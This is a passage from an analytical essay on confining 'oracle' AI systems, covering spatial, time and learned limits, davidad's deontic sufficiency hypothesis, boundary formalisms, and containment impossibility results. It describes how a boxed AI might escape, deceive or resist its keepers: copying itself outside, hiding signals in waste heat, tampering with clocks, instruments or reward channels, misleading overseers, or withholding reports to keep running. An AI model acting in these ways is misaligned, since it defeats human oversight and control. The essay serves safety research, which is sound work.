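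The two claims are compatible because one concerns the oracle's behaviour and the other its motives. Under the short specification, the oracle should stay inside, answer truthfully and not plot against its keepers. A utility function defines what the oracle tries to maximise, and has to produce that behaviour in a machine that will look for any route to a higher score. Armstrong calls the search for suitable motives "reverse ethics". A simple description of good behaviour doesn't guarantee a simple motive that produces it. For example, "maximise the number of correct answers" is very short, but it gives an oracle a reason to take over more computers. The description-length argument therefore supports firm rules and physical walls much better than the hope of finding a short, safe goal.

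Yudkowsky warned of this pattern four years before the 2012 paper. *Dreams of Friendliness* argues that clever schemes for avoiding the problem of giving an AI good values tend to run into it again, "concealed in Step 2". It criticizes, for example, the simple-sounding goal of affecting the outside world only by answering the programmers' questions as they meant them.

Each part of that goal takes work to specify. A running computer can't avoid affecting the outside world, if only through gravity, so somebody has to decide which effects count. The oracle must also know who the programmers are and what counts as a question. The hardest part is knowing what the programmers meant, because human intentions aren't a natural category, and a different kind of mind might not recognise them. In the extreme case, someone asks for the code of an AI that always does the right thing. To answer correctly,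 the oracle would already need a complete solution to the problem its designers hoped to avoid.

One reader asked whether it would be worth making the first friendly AI an oracle, or whether this would only add two "bits of safety" to the fifty the theory already supplied. Yudkowsky replied that Bostrom thought the idea might be important, so it was worth re-examining every year or so. But he said the right name would be "Friendly Oracle AI", because its builders couldn't skip any of the theoretical work.

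That is a strong objection to the idea that a useful oracle would be easy to build, but a weaker one to confinement alone. An oracle can misunderstand every question and still stay in its room. Only the last of the goal's four parts depends on what people intend, and a spatial restriction doesn't need that part.

Still, a physical limit can contain hidden values. Even a task that sounds simple, such as putting a strawberry on a plate, could be harder to define than "want what this person wants". If an agent's utility function is a natural mathematical object, a good theory of agents might define it briefly, and designers could then point to the person without listing anything the person values. "Put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" might take longer to define, because "undesirable" covers everything that people would mind.

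The argument depends on people having definite utility functions that somebody can extract. Human preferences are often inconsistent, and an AI can't directly observe what people would want in situations they have never faced. A short definition might therefore be very hard to apply. A spatial limit also has an advantage over the strawberry task because it can forbid deliberate effects outside the box whether or not anyone would mind them. The designers still have to specify which effects are deliberate and allow waste heat to escape.

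### Ruling out catastrophe without formalising ethics

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), by davidad, is the best-known recent version of the idea that safety doesn't require a complete ethics. Unlike an oracle, its AI would act in the world, possibly on a planetary scale. People would first build a detailed mathematical model of the world. An AI would then search for a plan, and a separate program would have to prove, within the model, that the plan was safe.

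The proof needs a definition of "safe". What davidad calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that such a definition is possible without formalising everything people value. ("Deontic" refers to what is permitted and forbidden.) Let *τ* be a possible course of events in the model. The hypothesis states that there are features

$$f_1(\tau), \dots, f_n(\tau) \in (-\infty, 0]$$

that people can understand, and that humanity is very likely to survive if all of them stay close to 0. It must also be feasible to keep them there with technology that science can reach. A feature might measure one kind of damage, with 0 meaning none.

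Suppose *Q* is the property that all the features are near 0. *Q* has to be strict enough to rule out killing everyone, but it can be much weaker than a property that captures everything humanity would endorse after ideal reflection. There is a huge range of properties between these two, and davidad finds it plausible that one of them is simple. The precedent is law, which has reduced harm by specifying more and more precisely which things are definitely bad, without defining a good life.

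*Safety first*, a summary that davidad had not reviewed, uses an analogy with hearing. Someone who knows nothing about music can still protect an audience's ears by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. According to the summary, such a partial definition might be enough for a few weeks, until people found a better one, but relying on it for decades could be risky. The bolder 2022 proposal suggested that the AI's plans might cover decades.

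For *Q* itself, davidad hoped to use boundaries, such as the membrane of a cell or the skin of a person. One way to make this precise is a Markov blanket, a layer *B* that separates an inside *I* from an outside *O* so that

$$P(I \mid B, O) = P(I \mid B)$$

Once the state of the layer is known, the outside gives no further information about the inside. The AI would have to avoid breaking through such layers. This would rule out violence and pandemics, which cross the layer from outside, but would not require the AI to cure cancer, which develops inside it. The forum post *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* points out that the AI could follow such a rule without valuing people for their own sake. In a comment on the post, davidad called this picture "my current best hope for deontic sufficiency".

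Armstrong's spatial restriction puts a single boundary around the machine, while the far more ambitious boundary proposal puts one around everyone who needs protection and lets the machine move among them. The boundary proposal also brings back some moral choices. Bacteria have membranes too, and a surgeon cuts through a patient's skin with permission, so somebody has to decide whose boundaries count and who may consent to a crossing. The 2022 proposal also called for *Q* to guarantee a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to keep their previous standard of living, but libertarians and communists would disagree about how to write that clause.

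In the discussion of the 2022 proposal, a reader restated the plan and found another version of Yudkowsky's Step 2. Finding a plan that passes the proof is essentially the task of building and aligning a powerful AI. Anything clever enough to find such a plan could also find gaps between the model and reality.

### What has become of the hypothesis

By March 2024 davidad considered the 2022 draft largely outdated. The draft had grown into Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

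That plan has changed too. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that leading AI models had improved faster than expected. The programme no longer needed to pay a special team to develop many of the abilities it required, because they were likely to arrive anyway. In May 2026 Nora Ammann, who took over as director when davidad became an adviser, reported in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* that the programme had moved the £18 million intended for that work into mathematical tools. She also judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. According to the same document, the pace of progress had disproved an earlier hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The programme's first applications will be in cybersecurity.

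None of this refutes the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, but the programme no longer tests it directly. Proving that a firewall blocks forbidden traffic is much easier than proving that a plan won't end humanity. The programme still describes safety partly as a limit on harm, such as an upper bound on how likely a bad outcome is compared with doing nothing. Ammann also accepts that these specifications involve choices about acceptable risk and competing preferences, and wants the people affected to help make them. The groups in Armstrong's argument would have to start negotiating again to make those choices.

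Meanwhile, davidad has become more hopeful that AI can understand ethics. In the 2026 dialogue, davidad claims that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models grasped a "natural abstraction" of being good, a concept that many different minds would arrive at because it makes sense of so much. On this view, alignment is much easier than davidad used to think, but the remaining risk, which davidad puts at 5–8%, is still unacceptable. If davidad is right, designers can build models that understand morality without having to formalise it, and the need to formalise it was the obstacle that the 2022 hypothesis was meant to avoid.

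Alfour denies that humans or language models have discovered any such concept. Alfour argues that models give contradictory answers when asked what a good policy would be, and that their answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. davidad concedes that models in 2026 often try to deceive their users and don't reliably act on the concept they have supposedly grasped. Non-moral limits are therefore useful even if models have grasped the concept, because designers who can't tell when a model will act on its moral knowledge need protection that works when it doesn't.

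### The moral cost of confinement

Armstrong compares the box to solitary confinement, which stops a human prisoner from dealing with the outside world. The comparison is meant to explain the method, but if an oracle can suffer, or has wishes that matter morally, boxing it may also wrong it. Some of the other precautions seem to raise the same concern. Resets erase the oracle's memories, nested virtual machines deceive it about where it is, and honeypots tempt it into behaviour for which its keepers may shut it down.

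Nobody knows whether an AI of this kind would have interests, and its keepers couldn't find out just by asking. An oracle that wanted to escape would have a reason to claim that it was suffering, so cautious keepers would learn to ignore such claims, including true ones. An oracle that could answer only "yes", "no" and "undetermined" couldn't report suffering unless someone asked about it.

A spatial limit does not protect anyone inside the box. An oracle could obey it while creating and deleting millions of simulated people. Its keepers could limit its memory and computing power, which would at least reduce the number. Or they could forbid it to simulate people in detail, but then they would have to define a person, which would raise the moral questions they had set aside.

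How much confinement harms an oracle depends on its goals. An oracle with no preference about where it runs may lose very little, while confinement would frustrate one that seeks more computing power to improve its answers. Designers might try to make an oracle that is content to be confined, though some people would think it wrong to design a mind to accept confinement.

For davidad, lasting human control over the future is an "anti-goal", and AIs should be able to revise the values people give them, even when their creators disagree. Permanent confinement would be hard to reconcile with that view. But trusting an AI in this way depends on evidence that its values are good, and an oracle's keepers confine it because they lack that evidence. Quarantine may be a fairer comparison than prison. Health authorities sometimes confine people who have done nothing wrong, because the danger to others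 is serious, and they owe those people decent conditions and release once the danger has passed. Keepers who took an oracle's interests seriously might save its earlier states instead of deleting them, and decide in advance what evidence would justify giving it more freedom. Kantians, utilitarians and libertarians would probably disagree about how much the oracle was owed, even if they all agreed on how to confine it.

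## Writing "stay inside the box" into an objective

A concrete wall confines an oracle whatever the oracle wants. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also hoped to make the oracle keep itself inside by writing the limit into the rules or the utility function that guide its choices. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* divides the instruction into three terms that need definitions: "the oracle", "the box" and "staying in". An oracle that wanted something outside its box could exploit any gap in the wording. Programmers know many cases of code that caused chaos by doing exactly what they wrote, and the paper traces the worry back to the golem of Prague, the artificial servant of Jewish legend.

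### What counts as the oracle

If "the oracle" means one particular computer, the oracle can obey the limit by sending a copy of its program to another computer and leaving the original where it is. Armstrong's definition therefore covers exact and slightly modified copies, any code that behaves similarly, and any collection of smaller programs that together behave like the oracle. It might also have to cover systems with similar goals.

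Each addition needs a measure of similarity. Comparing code character by character is easy but misleading. Changing one character can break a program, while translating a program into another programming language changes nearly every character but not its behaviour. Comparing behaviour is closer to what the keepers care about, but two programs that agree on a million test questions may disagree on the next one, and no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike.

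Collections of programs are harder still. An oracle might answer three separate questions by writing one program that searches for plans, another that predicts how people react, and a third that drafts messages. Each would be ordinary software, but someone who connected them might have something close to the oracle running outside the box.

The definition can also be too wide. If every system that answers questions in the same way counts as the oracle, a similar machine that a rival company built independently counts too. If the objective lowered the oracle's score whenever "the oracle" existed outside the box, the oracle could raise its score by getting the rival machine destroyed. The rule should therefore cover only what the oracle causes, as in "do not cause a copy of yourself to run outside the box".

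### A box the oracle cannot move

Armstrong considered "the box" easier to define than "staying in". The definition of the box must not depend on anything the oracle can change. If the box were "the space enclosed by lead walls", an oracle could take over a whole city without breaking the rule by first getting somebody to build a lead wall around it.

Astronomical coordinates don't depend on walls, but they need a reference point. The Earth travels around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so if the box were defined by its position relative to the Sun, a room ten metres long would leave those coordinates in about a third of a millisecond. Coordinates fixed to the Earth would move with the room. But if the oracle finds its position from a beacon or satellite signals, anyone who moves the beacon or fakes the signals changes which region the oracle treats as the box.

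It would be better to define the box as the region that certain walls enclosed on the day before the keepers first switched the oracle on, with its position fixed relative to the ground. The oracle cannot change where the walls stood that day. However, if the keepers later move the hardware to another building, the oracle will be outside its box without having done anything. And if they keep the right to redraw the box, the oracle can gain space by persuading them to enlarge it.

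### Waste heat and laser beams

"Staying in" has to allow some effects on the outside world. In Armstrong's example, the oracle's waste heat may leave the box, but the oracle may not build a laser to blast its way out. A few stray electrons may also leave, since no designer could stop them.

The goal that Yudkowsky criticised in *Dreams of Friendliness*, of affecting the world only through answers, would forbid even these. Its imagined supporter wants to give any other effect infinite negative utility. Gravity alone makes that rule impossible to obey, because a hard disk's pull on everything nearby changes whenever its arm moves. For an arm of mass *m* that moves a short distance *d* towards an object at distance *r*, the change in the object's acceleration is about

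$$\frac{2Gmd}{r^3}$$

where *G* is the gravitational constant. If a one-gram arm moves two centimetres and the object is a metre away, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres per second squared. After one second, an object that was free to move would have shifted by roughly the width of a neutron. Yudkowsky adds that chaotic systems such as the weather can magnify tiny disturbances into large ones, so even these effects may not stay small.

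An infinite penalty for something unavoidable leaves the oracle with no way to choose. Suppose plan A is to answer the question, which is worth 10, and plan B is to burn through the wall. Even if plan A had only one chance in 10³⁰ of affecting anything outside, the expected utilities would be

$$EU(A) = (1 - 10^{-30}) \times 10 + 10^{-30} \times (-\infty) = -\infty$$

$$EU(B) = -\infty$$

The difference between them, −∞ − (−∞), has no defined value, so the oracle has no reason to prefer answering. Its next action depends on accidents of its programming, such as which plan it considered first. Yudkowsky compares the infinite penalty to an exclamation mark at the end of an order. A human employee would understand the emphasis, but in the calculation it removes every distinction between plans.

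A finite penalty makes the plans comparable again, but the oracle would then leave the box whenever it expected to gain more than the penalty. Designers could instead tell the oracle to minimise the probability of any outside effect first, and to consider the quality of its answer only to break ties. Exact ties would almost never occur, so the oracle would choose the plan least likely to have an outside effect, which would probably be to do nothing. A threshold is more practical. The oracle rules out every plan that has more than a chosen probability of causing more than a chosen amount of change, then gives the best answer it can with the remaining plans. The designers then have to decide how to measure change, a problem studied in research on impact penalties.

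Measuring energy would not distinguish waste heat from a laser beam. A rack of computers might give off ten kilowatts of heat, while a one-milliwatt laser pointer can send a message across the street. Any power limit strict enough to forbid the pointer would also forbid the computers.

Designers could better separate accidental effects from deliberate ones by asking whether the oracle would have chosen the same plan if its effects stopped at the walls. Its computers would still give off heat, but it would have no reason to aim a beam at a receiver outside. An oracle that didn't care about heat might pass this test and still run its processors until the building caught fire, so the designers need to limit the size of accidental effects as well as forbid deliberate ones. They would also have to watch for signals hidden in permitted effects, because an oracle could spell out a message in the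 warmth of the outer wall by alternating between heavy computation and idleness.

To reward an oracle for staying inside its box, developers have to observe whether it did. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a variable "latent" for people who can't observe it directly. Neptune was latent for most astronomers even after they had included it in their model of the solar system, but not for Johann Galle, who could observe it through a telescope. Developers can't give direct feedback about variables that are latent for them, so a training objective can't depend directly on those variables. In training, "stay inside the box" therefore becomes "let no instrument record you outside the box", which an oracle could do by tampering with the instruments.

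### A clock the oracle must use

Time limits cause similar problems. The unit is easy to define, because physicists already define a second as 9,192,631,770 periods of a particular radiation from caesium atoms. An oracle that uses this definition can't treat a thousand years as a second, but it still has to consult a clock, and the clock has to be accurate.

A program's own record of time can easily be wrong. If the keepers pause the oracle overnight or restore it from a saved state, it may go on working as if no time had passed, so the rule should specify a clock outside the program and when the oracle must read it.

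If the rule is "finish before this clock shows noon", an oracle that needs more time has an incentive to stop the clock. Stopping the clock doesn't help if the rule is "finish before noon", but the designers must then identify real time within the oracle's model of the world. The keepers can avoid this choice by putting the clock outside the box and connecting it to a switch that cuts the oracle's power at noon. This works even if the oracle's model of time is completely wrong, although it wouldn't stop a copy running somewhere else.

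*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) suggests counting a program's steps and forcing it into a final state once it reaches a limit. It also suggests a penalty for running too long that is larger than the highest reward the system could receive. A finite penalty is enough because the reward has a known maximum, unlike the value of saving an unlimited number of simulated people. Counting steps requires no theory of time, but a faster computer can do the same number of steps in less time, and the counter doesn't include steps taken by copies of the program.

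A deadline for each answer reduces an oracle's reasons to seize resources. An oracle that cares only about its current answer has nothing to gain from a computer factory if the answer is due in ten minutes. It could still gain from breaking into computers that already exist, since that might take seconds. A short deadline also doesn't keep the oracle's effects nearby, because a radio signal travels about 180 million kilometres in ten minutes, further than the distance to the Sun. Deadlines therefore work best when combined with a spatial limit.

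### When the oracle discovers new physics

Suppose the designers use Newtonian physics to write the rule that every part of the oracle must be inside region *R* at every time *t*. Newtonian physics has a single time for the whole universe. The oracle then learns relativity, in which people moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events are happening now. When Mars is 20 light-minutes away, someone on Earth and someone flying past Earth at half the speed of light would disagree by ten minutes about which moment on Mars is happening now. The *t* in the rule therefore no longer refers to a single definite time.

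For a machine that stays in a room, the difference is far too small to matter, and a sensible reader would keep applying the rule. Armstrong worried that an oracle that takes its definitions literally might discover that "electrons" or "wave-functions" don't exist and conclude that every restriction stated in those terms is meaningless.

No theory of physics includes the box as a basic object. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which deals with agents that are part of the world they reason about, observes that everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models. These models leave out most of the physical detail, and from one point of view their contents are "less real" than atoms and quarks. The same is true of rooms and walls. Whenever an oracle revises its theory of physics, it has to work out again which parts of the new theory correspond to the wall.

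The 2012 paper proposed that the oracle shut down automatically if a new theory makes its limits meaningless, and that people rewrite the limits before restarting it. This doesn't require anyone to foresee the new theory, and it lets people decide what the old words should now mean. But something has to detect that the meaning has changed, which is hard if the change is gradual. An oracle that is trying to keep running may also not report the change. And if its keepers use it for physics research, the shutdowns would interrupt their work when it produces the most valuable results.

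### De Blanc's translation method

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, looked for a way for an agent to carry its goal over to a new model of the world. In one example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It has learned classical physics, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic objects, it may no longer know how to judge whether a state of the world meets its goal.

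An agent can avoid this crisis if its goal refers only to what its sensors report, because the possible reports stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc considered this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world itself, and an agent may manipulate the signals meant to represent it.

De Blanc's method applies to simple models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent's sensors give a reading that depends on that state. For each action *x*, the old model, *O*₀, has a table *T*₀ˣ of the probabilities of moving between states. It also has a table *A*₀ of the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. The new model, *O*₁, has corresponding tables, *T*₁ˣ and *A*₁.

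The agent first looks for a translation, *φ*, that gives each new state a probability of corresponding to each old one. It also looks for a reverse translation, which de Blanc writes as *φ*⁻¹ even though it may not be an exact inverse. A good pair of translations lets either model stand in for the other. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate the prediction back, and get nearly the same result as the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict nearly the same sensor readings.

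The method chooses the pair that minimises the total mismatch:

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, which is zero when they are identical. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each of the sensor terms, which makes the multiplication impossible. This version follows the paper's explanation in words.) The agent then scores each new state by translating it into old states and averaging their utilities:

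$$U_{\text{new}} = U_{\text{old}} \circ \phi$$

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's program started from random translations and improved them in small steps. It got stuck at several different solutions, and the table shows the correspondence from the best of ten runs. The last column applies the same translation to a spatial limit, which de Blanc did not test.

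| New location | Corresponding old location | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the agent must stay in the two left-hand locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over perfectly because the right end looks different from everywhere else. The spatial limit carries over less well, because the old boundary lay between two locations that looked the same to the agent, and the new middle location is half inside the box and half outside. The designers could keep the agent in the first two locations by forbidding anything that scores below 1, but they would have to make that decision themselves. They would do better to place the boundary at something as distinctive as the end of the corridor.

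De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions. De Blanc suggested that programmers could specify a whole family of models in advance and translate the goal into all of them before switching the agent on. This would prepare the agent for any model in the family, but not for one that nobody had imagined. Automatic shutdown is most useful in that case. An oracle could combine the two remedies by translating its limits when the remaining mismatch between the models was small and shutting down when it was large.

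### Concepts that survive a change of theory

The more recent *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) helps show which limits are likely to survive. It considers two ideal reasoners who make the same predictions about what they will observe but explain the observations with different hidden variables. It gives conditions under which one reasoner's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the other's, so that the concept can be translated. The conditions for a "natural latent" are roughly that separate parts of the evidence are each enough to infer the variable, and that once the variable is known, learning one part doesn't help predict the others. If these conditions hold approximately, so does the guarantee.

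The position of a concrete wall is a good candidate for a concept that survives a change of theory. Each of a thousand photographs shows where the wall is, and once we know that, we can't use the small errors in one photograph to predict the errors in another. The purpose of an action is a much weaker candidate, because a single observation of a laser beam may not show whether anyone aimed it. This suggests that "the box" will survive a change of theory better than "staying in", at least if "staying in" depends on what the oracle intended.

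The theorem assumes that the two reasoners already agree in their predictions. Scientists often adopt a new theory because it predicts something different, so the result applies best where the old and new theories nearly agree, as Newton's physics and relativity do inside an ordinary room.

### Drawing the boundary by cause and effect

Designers could also define the box by what affects what, without mentioning walls or coordinates. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* summarises this idea, which the AI researcher Andrew Critch developed for living things. Critch builds on the Markov blanket, the separating layer that davidad hoped to use to protect people. He divides it into an active part, which carries influence outwards, and a passive part, which carries influence inwards. In an oracle, the active part would be the screen that shows its answers, and the passive part would be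 the keyboard.

Let *V* be the state of the oracle's interior, *A* the active part of the boundary, *P* the passive part, and *E* the environment. Critch measures leaks from the inside to the outside, which are called exfiltration, by

$$\text{Exfil} = \operatorname{Agg}_t \; I\big(P_{t+1}, E_{t+1};\; V_t \,\big|\, A_t, P_t, E_t\big)$$

*I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another, and Agg combines the values for different times, for example by averaging them. The formula measures how much more we could learn about what happens outside next by looking at the oracle's interior, if we already knew what was on the screen, on the keyboard and in the environment. If the result is zero, the oracle's interior influences the world only through its screen. A fan that sped up audibly whenever the processor was busy might leak one bit per second. A matching quantity,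 infiltration, measures leaks in the other direction.

This is a promising definition of "staying in", because it allows for imperfect boxes and doesn't need a list of every way out. A limit in bits would permit steady waste heat but forbid a message hidden in temperature changes. But it wouldn't prevent physical damage. A laser that burned through the wall at constant power, whatever the oracle was computing, would score zero because it would reveal nothing about the oracle's interior. Designers would still need a separate limit on physical force.

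The score also depends on which possible events the designers include. Suppose an oracle would send a hidden signal only if somebody asked about shutting it down. If the designers' model gives that question zero probability, the measured leak is zero. The designers need to ask what would happen if someone intervened in the system, including in ways nobody has tried.

A further difficulty is that the program can move. An ordinary Markov blanket consists of variables that the designers choose in advance, such as the temperatures and voltages at the surface of a particular rack of computers, so it still surrounds that rack after the program has moved elsewhere. To follow the program, the model would need a variable for "wherever the oracle is now", which the designers could provide only if they could already identify the oracle. Critch's definition therefore suits a machine that stays in one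 place, but it doesn't solve the problem of copies. A related gap, according to the summary, is that it isn't clear how to specify the environment in advance except roughly as everything that isn't the thing being protected.

*Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* raises the moral objection that no finite set of rules would guarantee humanity's survival, and that a rule such as "don't interfere with others' boundaries" could lead to a dystopia. This is a serious problem for an AI meant to act in the world under such a rule, but an oracle's box only has to stop one machine's influence from spreading.

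*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) defines a "boundaried Markov process", which places an explicit boundary between agent and environment in a computational setting. This avoids having to find the boundary in physical detail, but it doesn't show how to find one around a real machine.

Companies that sell AI agents have taken a more practical route, letting a person decide which files, commands, networks and other resources an agent may use. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found such a mechanism in 16 production systems, 6 plugins and 4 academic papers. Some products offer a simple choice of modes, such as "workspace-write" and "danger-full-access" in OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

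An operating system already has an exact definition of a folder, so designers don't have to supply one to the agent, and new discoveries in physics won't invalidate it. This makes a folder much easier to specify as a box than a region of space. But it is a weaker box, because an agent that may write only to one folder can still put a program there that somebody later runs elsewhere. The survey treats the layer that enforces a boundary as a separate design choice, and software outside the model can enforce a boundary even if the model doesn't understand it.

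### Whether containment is computable

Even with perfect definitions, the keepers would want to know in advance whether an oracle will obey. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that knowing this is impossible in principle. The argument starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will finish or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input.

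Suppose we had a perfect checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), that could always tell whether program *R* would harm people when given input *D*. For any program *T* and input *I*, we could build a program called HaltHarm that runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where *T* can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful if *T* finishes. HaltHarm would cause harm exactly when *T* finishes, so applying the checker to HaltHarm would tell us whether *T* finishes. Turing and Church proved that no algorithm can do this for every program and input, so the perfect checker can't exist. The same proof works if we replace "causes harm" with "sends a signal out of the box".

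Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program on any input. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy requires the perfect checker, so they conclude that containment is incomputable.

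*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), accepts the theorem but points out that it concerns arbitrary programs. Engineers need to know about the particular program they are building. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

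One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples now supports this reply. A "busy beaver" is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops, and no general method can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016, the longest-running program with five working states that was known to stop did so after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had settled the behaviour of about 40 others. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining cases and proved that no five-state program that stops runs for longer. The proof did not require a general method, but it took decades of work on programs far simpler than any modern AI.

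Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of the reply, acknowledging that engineers can formally verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. But they consider the restrictions too severe for a machine that takes in the state of the world and works on epidemics or poverty. CSER answers that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want to solve aren't arbitrary. It also accepts that a complex AI may be unpredictable in practice and that this could be very dangerous.

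CSER's account of what the theorem proves is more convincing. The definition of containment also matters, because it requires the control strategy to let every harmless program run. An oracle's operators can be stricter and run only programs proven safe. They will reject many harmless ones, but that is acceptable when a mistake could be catastrophic. Isolating an AI doesn't require predicting anything either, although Alfonseca and colleagues would reply that complete isolation means giving up the AI's benefits.

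Melo and colleagues also accept that no procedure can check every AI, and propose building systems from parts already proved safe. Their simplest design puts a filter, called the judge, after a model that always finishes. The system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless one. This avoids testing every possible input, which would be infeasible even for a finite machine. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible questions of 125 characters at eight bits each. The guarantee can fail if the model runs in a loop, as it does in an agent, because the judge checks each output separately and the loop may never end, which is another reason to limit the number of steps.

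Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the impossibility results. No algorithm can certify that a highly capable general AI behaves safely and be infallible, complete and tractable all at once. This holds even for finite hardware if the method must cover every possible finite machine. The result doesn't rule out certification that rejects some safe designs, because an oracle's keepers who accept this have given up completeness. Gumbau Mezquita also asks whether a certified system stays safe once it can modify itself. Keepers can avoid much of this problem by storing the oracle's code where the oracle can't change it and resetting the system after each run.

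Melo and colleagues consider writing the judge the main practical difficulty of their design. To enforce "stay inside the box", the judge would have to detect a copy of the oracle hidden in an answer and predict what would happen if somebody ran it.

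## Training a system to keep within limits

The 2012 paper considers teaching an oracle its limits through training, as an alternative to defining them. The keepers would reward it for respecting a limit and punish it for crossing one, until its behaviour followed the limit. A small child learns where the garden ends in a similar way, by being fetched back. This kind of training is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

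*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* calls training "black-box" control, because the keepers can't tell what the system has learned by reading its code. It places trained motives at one end of a scale, explicit utility functions at the other and programmed rules in between. Teaching an AI to be safe is much easier than writing a utility function with the same effect, but finding out a trained AI's real aims is much harder than checking that an AI follows a given utility function.

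### A signal, a body and a tick

The 2012 paper sketches three schemes. One uses an input signal to control where the software works and how many copies run. The software learns in training to do nothing unless it receives the signal. If a weak transmitter supplies the signal only inside the box, a copy on a computer outside it stays idle. The keepers don't have to specify what counts as a copy, which was a major difficulty with the explicit definition.

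A fixed signal is easy to record, though, and whoever copied the software could copy the recording too. The training also wouldn't carry over to new programs, so an oracle that writes code for its keepers could write one that solves similar problems without needing the signal. Engineers could make the system more secure by encrypting the software and sending the key with the signal, so that a copy elsewhere couldn't run. This would be capability control, because it would no longer rely on anything the software had learned.

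Another scheme gives the software a slow body on wheels and punishes it whenever the body leaves a certain area. The hope is that the software will come to treat itself as one thing in one place, as an animal does. Slowness makes the lesson easier to teach. A body that travels at speed *v* to a distance *d* beyond the edge, and then comes back, spends at least

$$\frac{2d}{v}$$

outside. At ten centimetres a second, a trip of one metre takes 20 seconds, so a trainer who checks every second can punish it about 20 times. Nothing in the body's training resembles sending a copy of the program over a network, which is how an oracle would be more likely to leave its box.

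To learn a time limit, the software receives a regular tick throughout its training and learns to measure durations by it. If it has always had 600 ticks to answer a question, at one tick a second, it can keep to a ten-minute deadline without a definition of the second. Like the clock in an explicit deadline, the tick has to stay out of the oracle's control, because slowing it to one a minute would extend the deadline to ten hours.

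### Protecting the reward

A system that learns from rewards has a reason to take control of them. If the reward reaches it as a number on a wire, the easiest way to score well may be to write the number itself. The 2012 paper therefore adds the idea of encrypting the reward signals. For example, the keepers could attach to each reward a code that they compute with a secret key, and the training program could ignore any reward without a valid code. If the code is 128 bits long, a single guess succeeds with probability

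$$2^{-128} \approx 3 \times 10^{-39}$$

Encryption protects the reward on its way from the keepers to the machine. It doesn't help if the system gains control of the program that checks the codes, because the system can then switch off the check. The system can also earn genuine rewards by misleading the person who gives them, and this becomes more attractive by comparison as the encryption improves.

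### Why learned limits might hold better

An explicit rule fails wherever its wording has a gap. A system that had learned from thousands of examples what staying inside means might refuse to burn through a wall with a laser, even if nobody had listed lasers as forbidden. Armstrong argues that an oracle that understands a limit as its keepers intend will obey the spirit of the limit, not just the letter. It may even pick up a pattern that its trainers hadn't noticed.

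According to the companion paper, learned limits should also be "somewhat more robust" when the oracle changes its model of the world. An oracle that replaces Newton's physics with relativity still receives the tick and can still use it to measure time. The limit is more robust because it is tied to what the system senses instead of to a theory, so De Blanc's objection to goals about sensor readings applies here as well.

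Armstrong thought it very possible that human feedback would provide most of the training for a "seed AI", an early system that goes on to improve itself. Developers of language models now rely heavily on several kinds of feedback, so those models' behaviour is the best available evidence of how well systems keep to limits they learned in training.

### Limits in unfamiliar situations

Suppose yellow tape marks the edge of the area where a wheeled robot is allowed to move. One program learns to stay within the area, and another learns to avoid yellow tape. Both earn the same rewards in every training run, so the rewards don't help select the right one. The difference appears only when somebody moves the tape. More runs of the same kind wouldn't help, because even a thousand without a failure are evidence only about similar situations.

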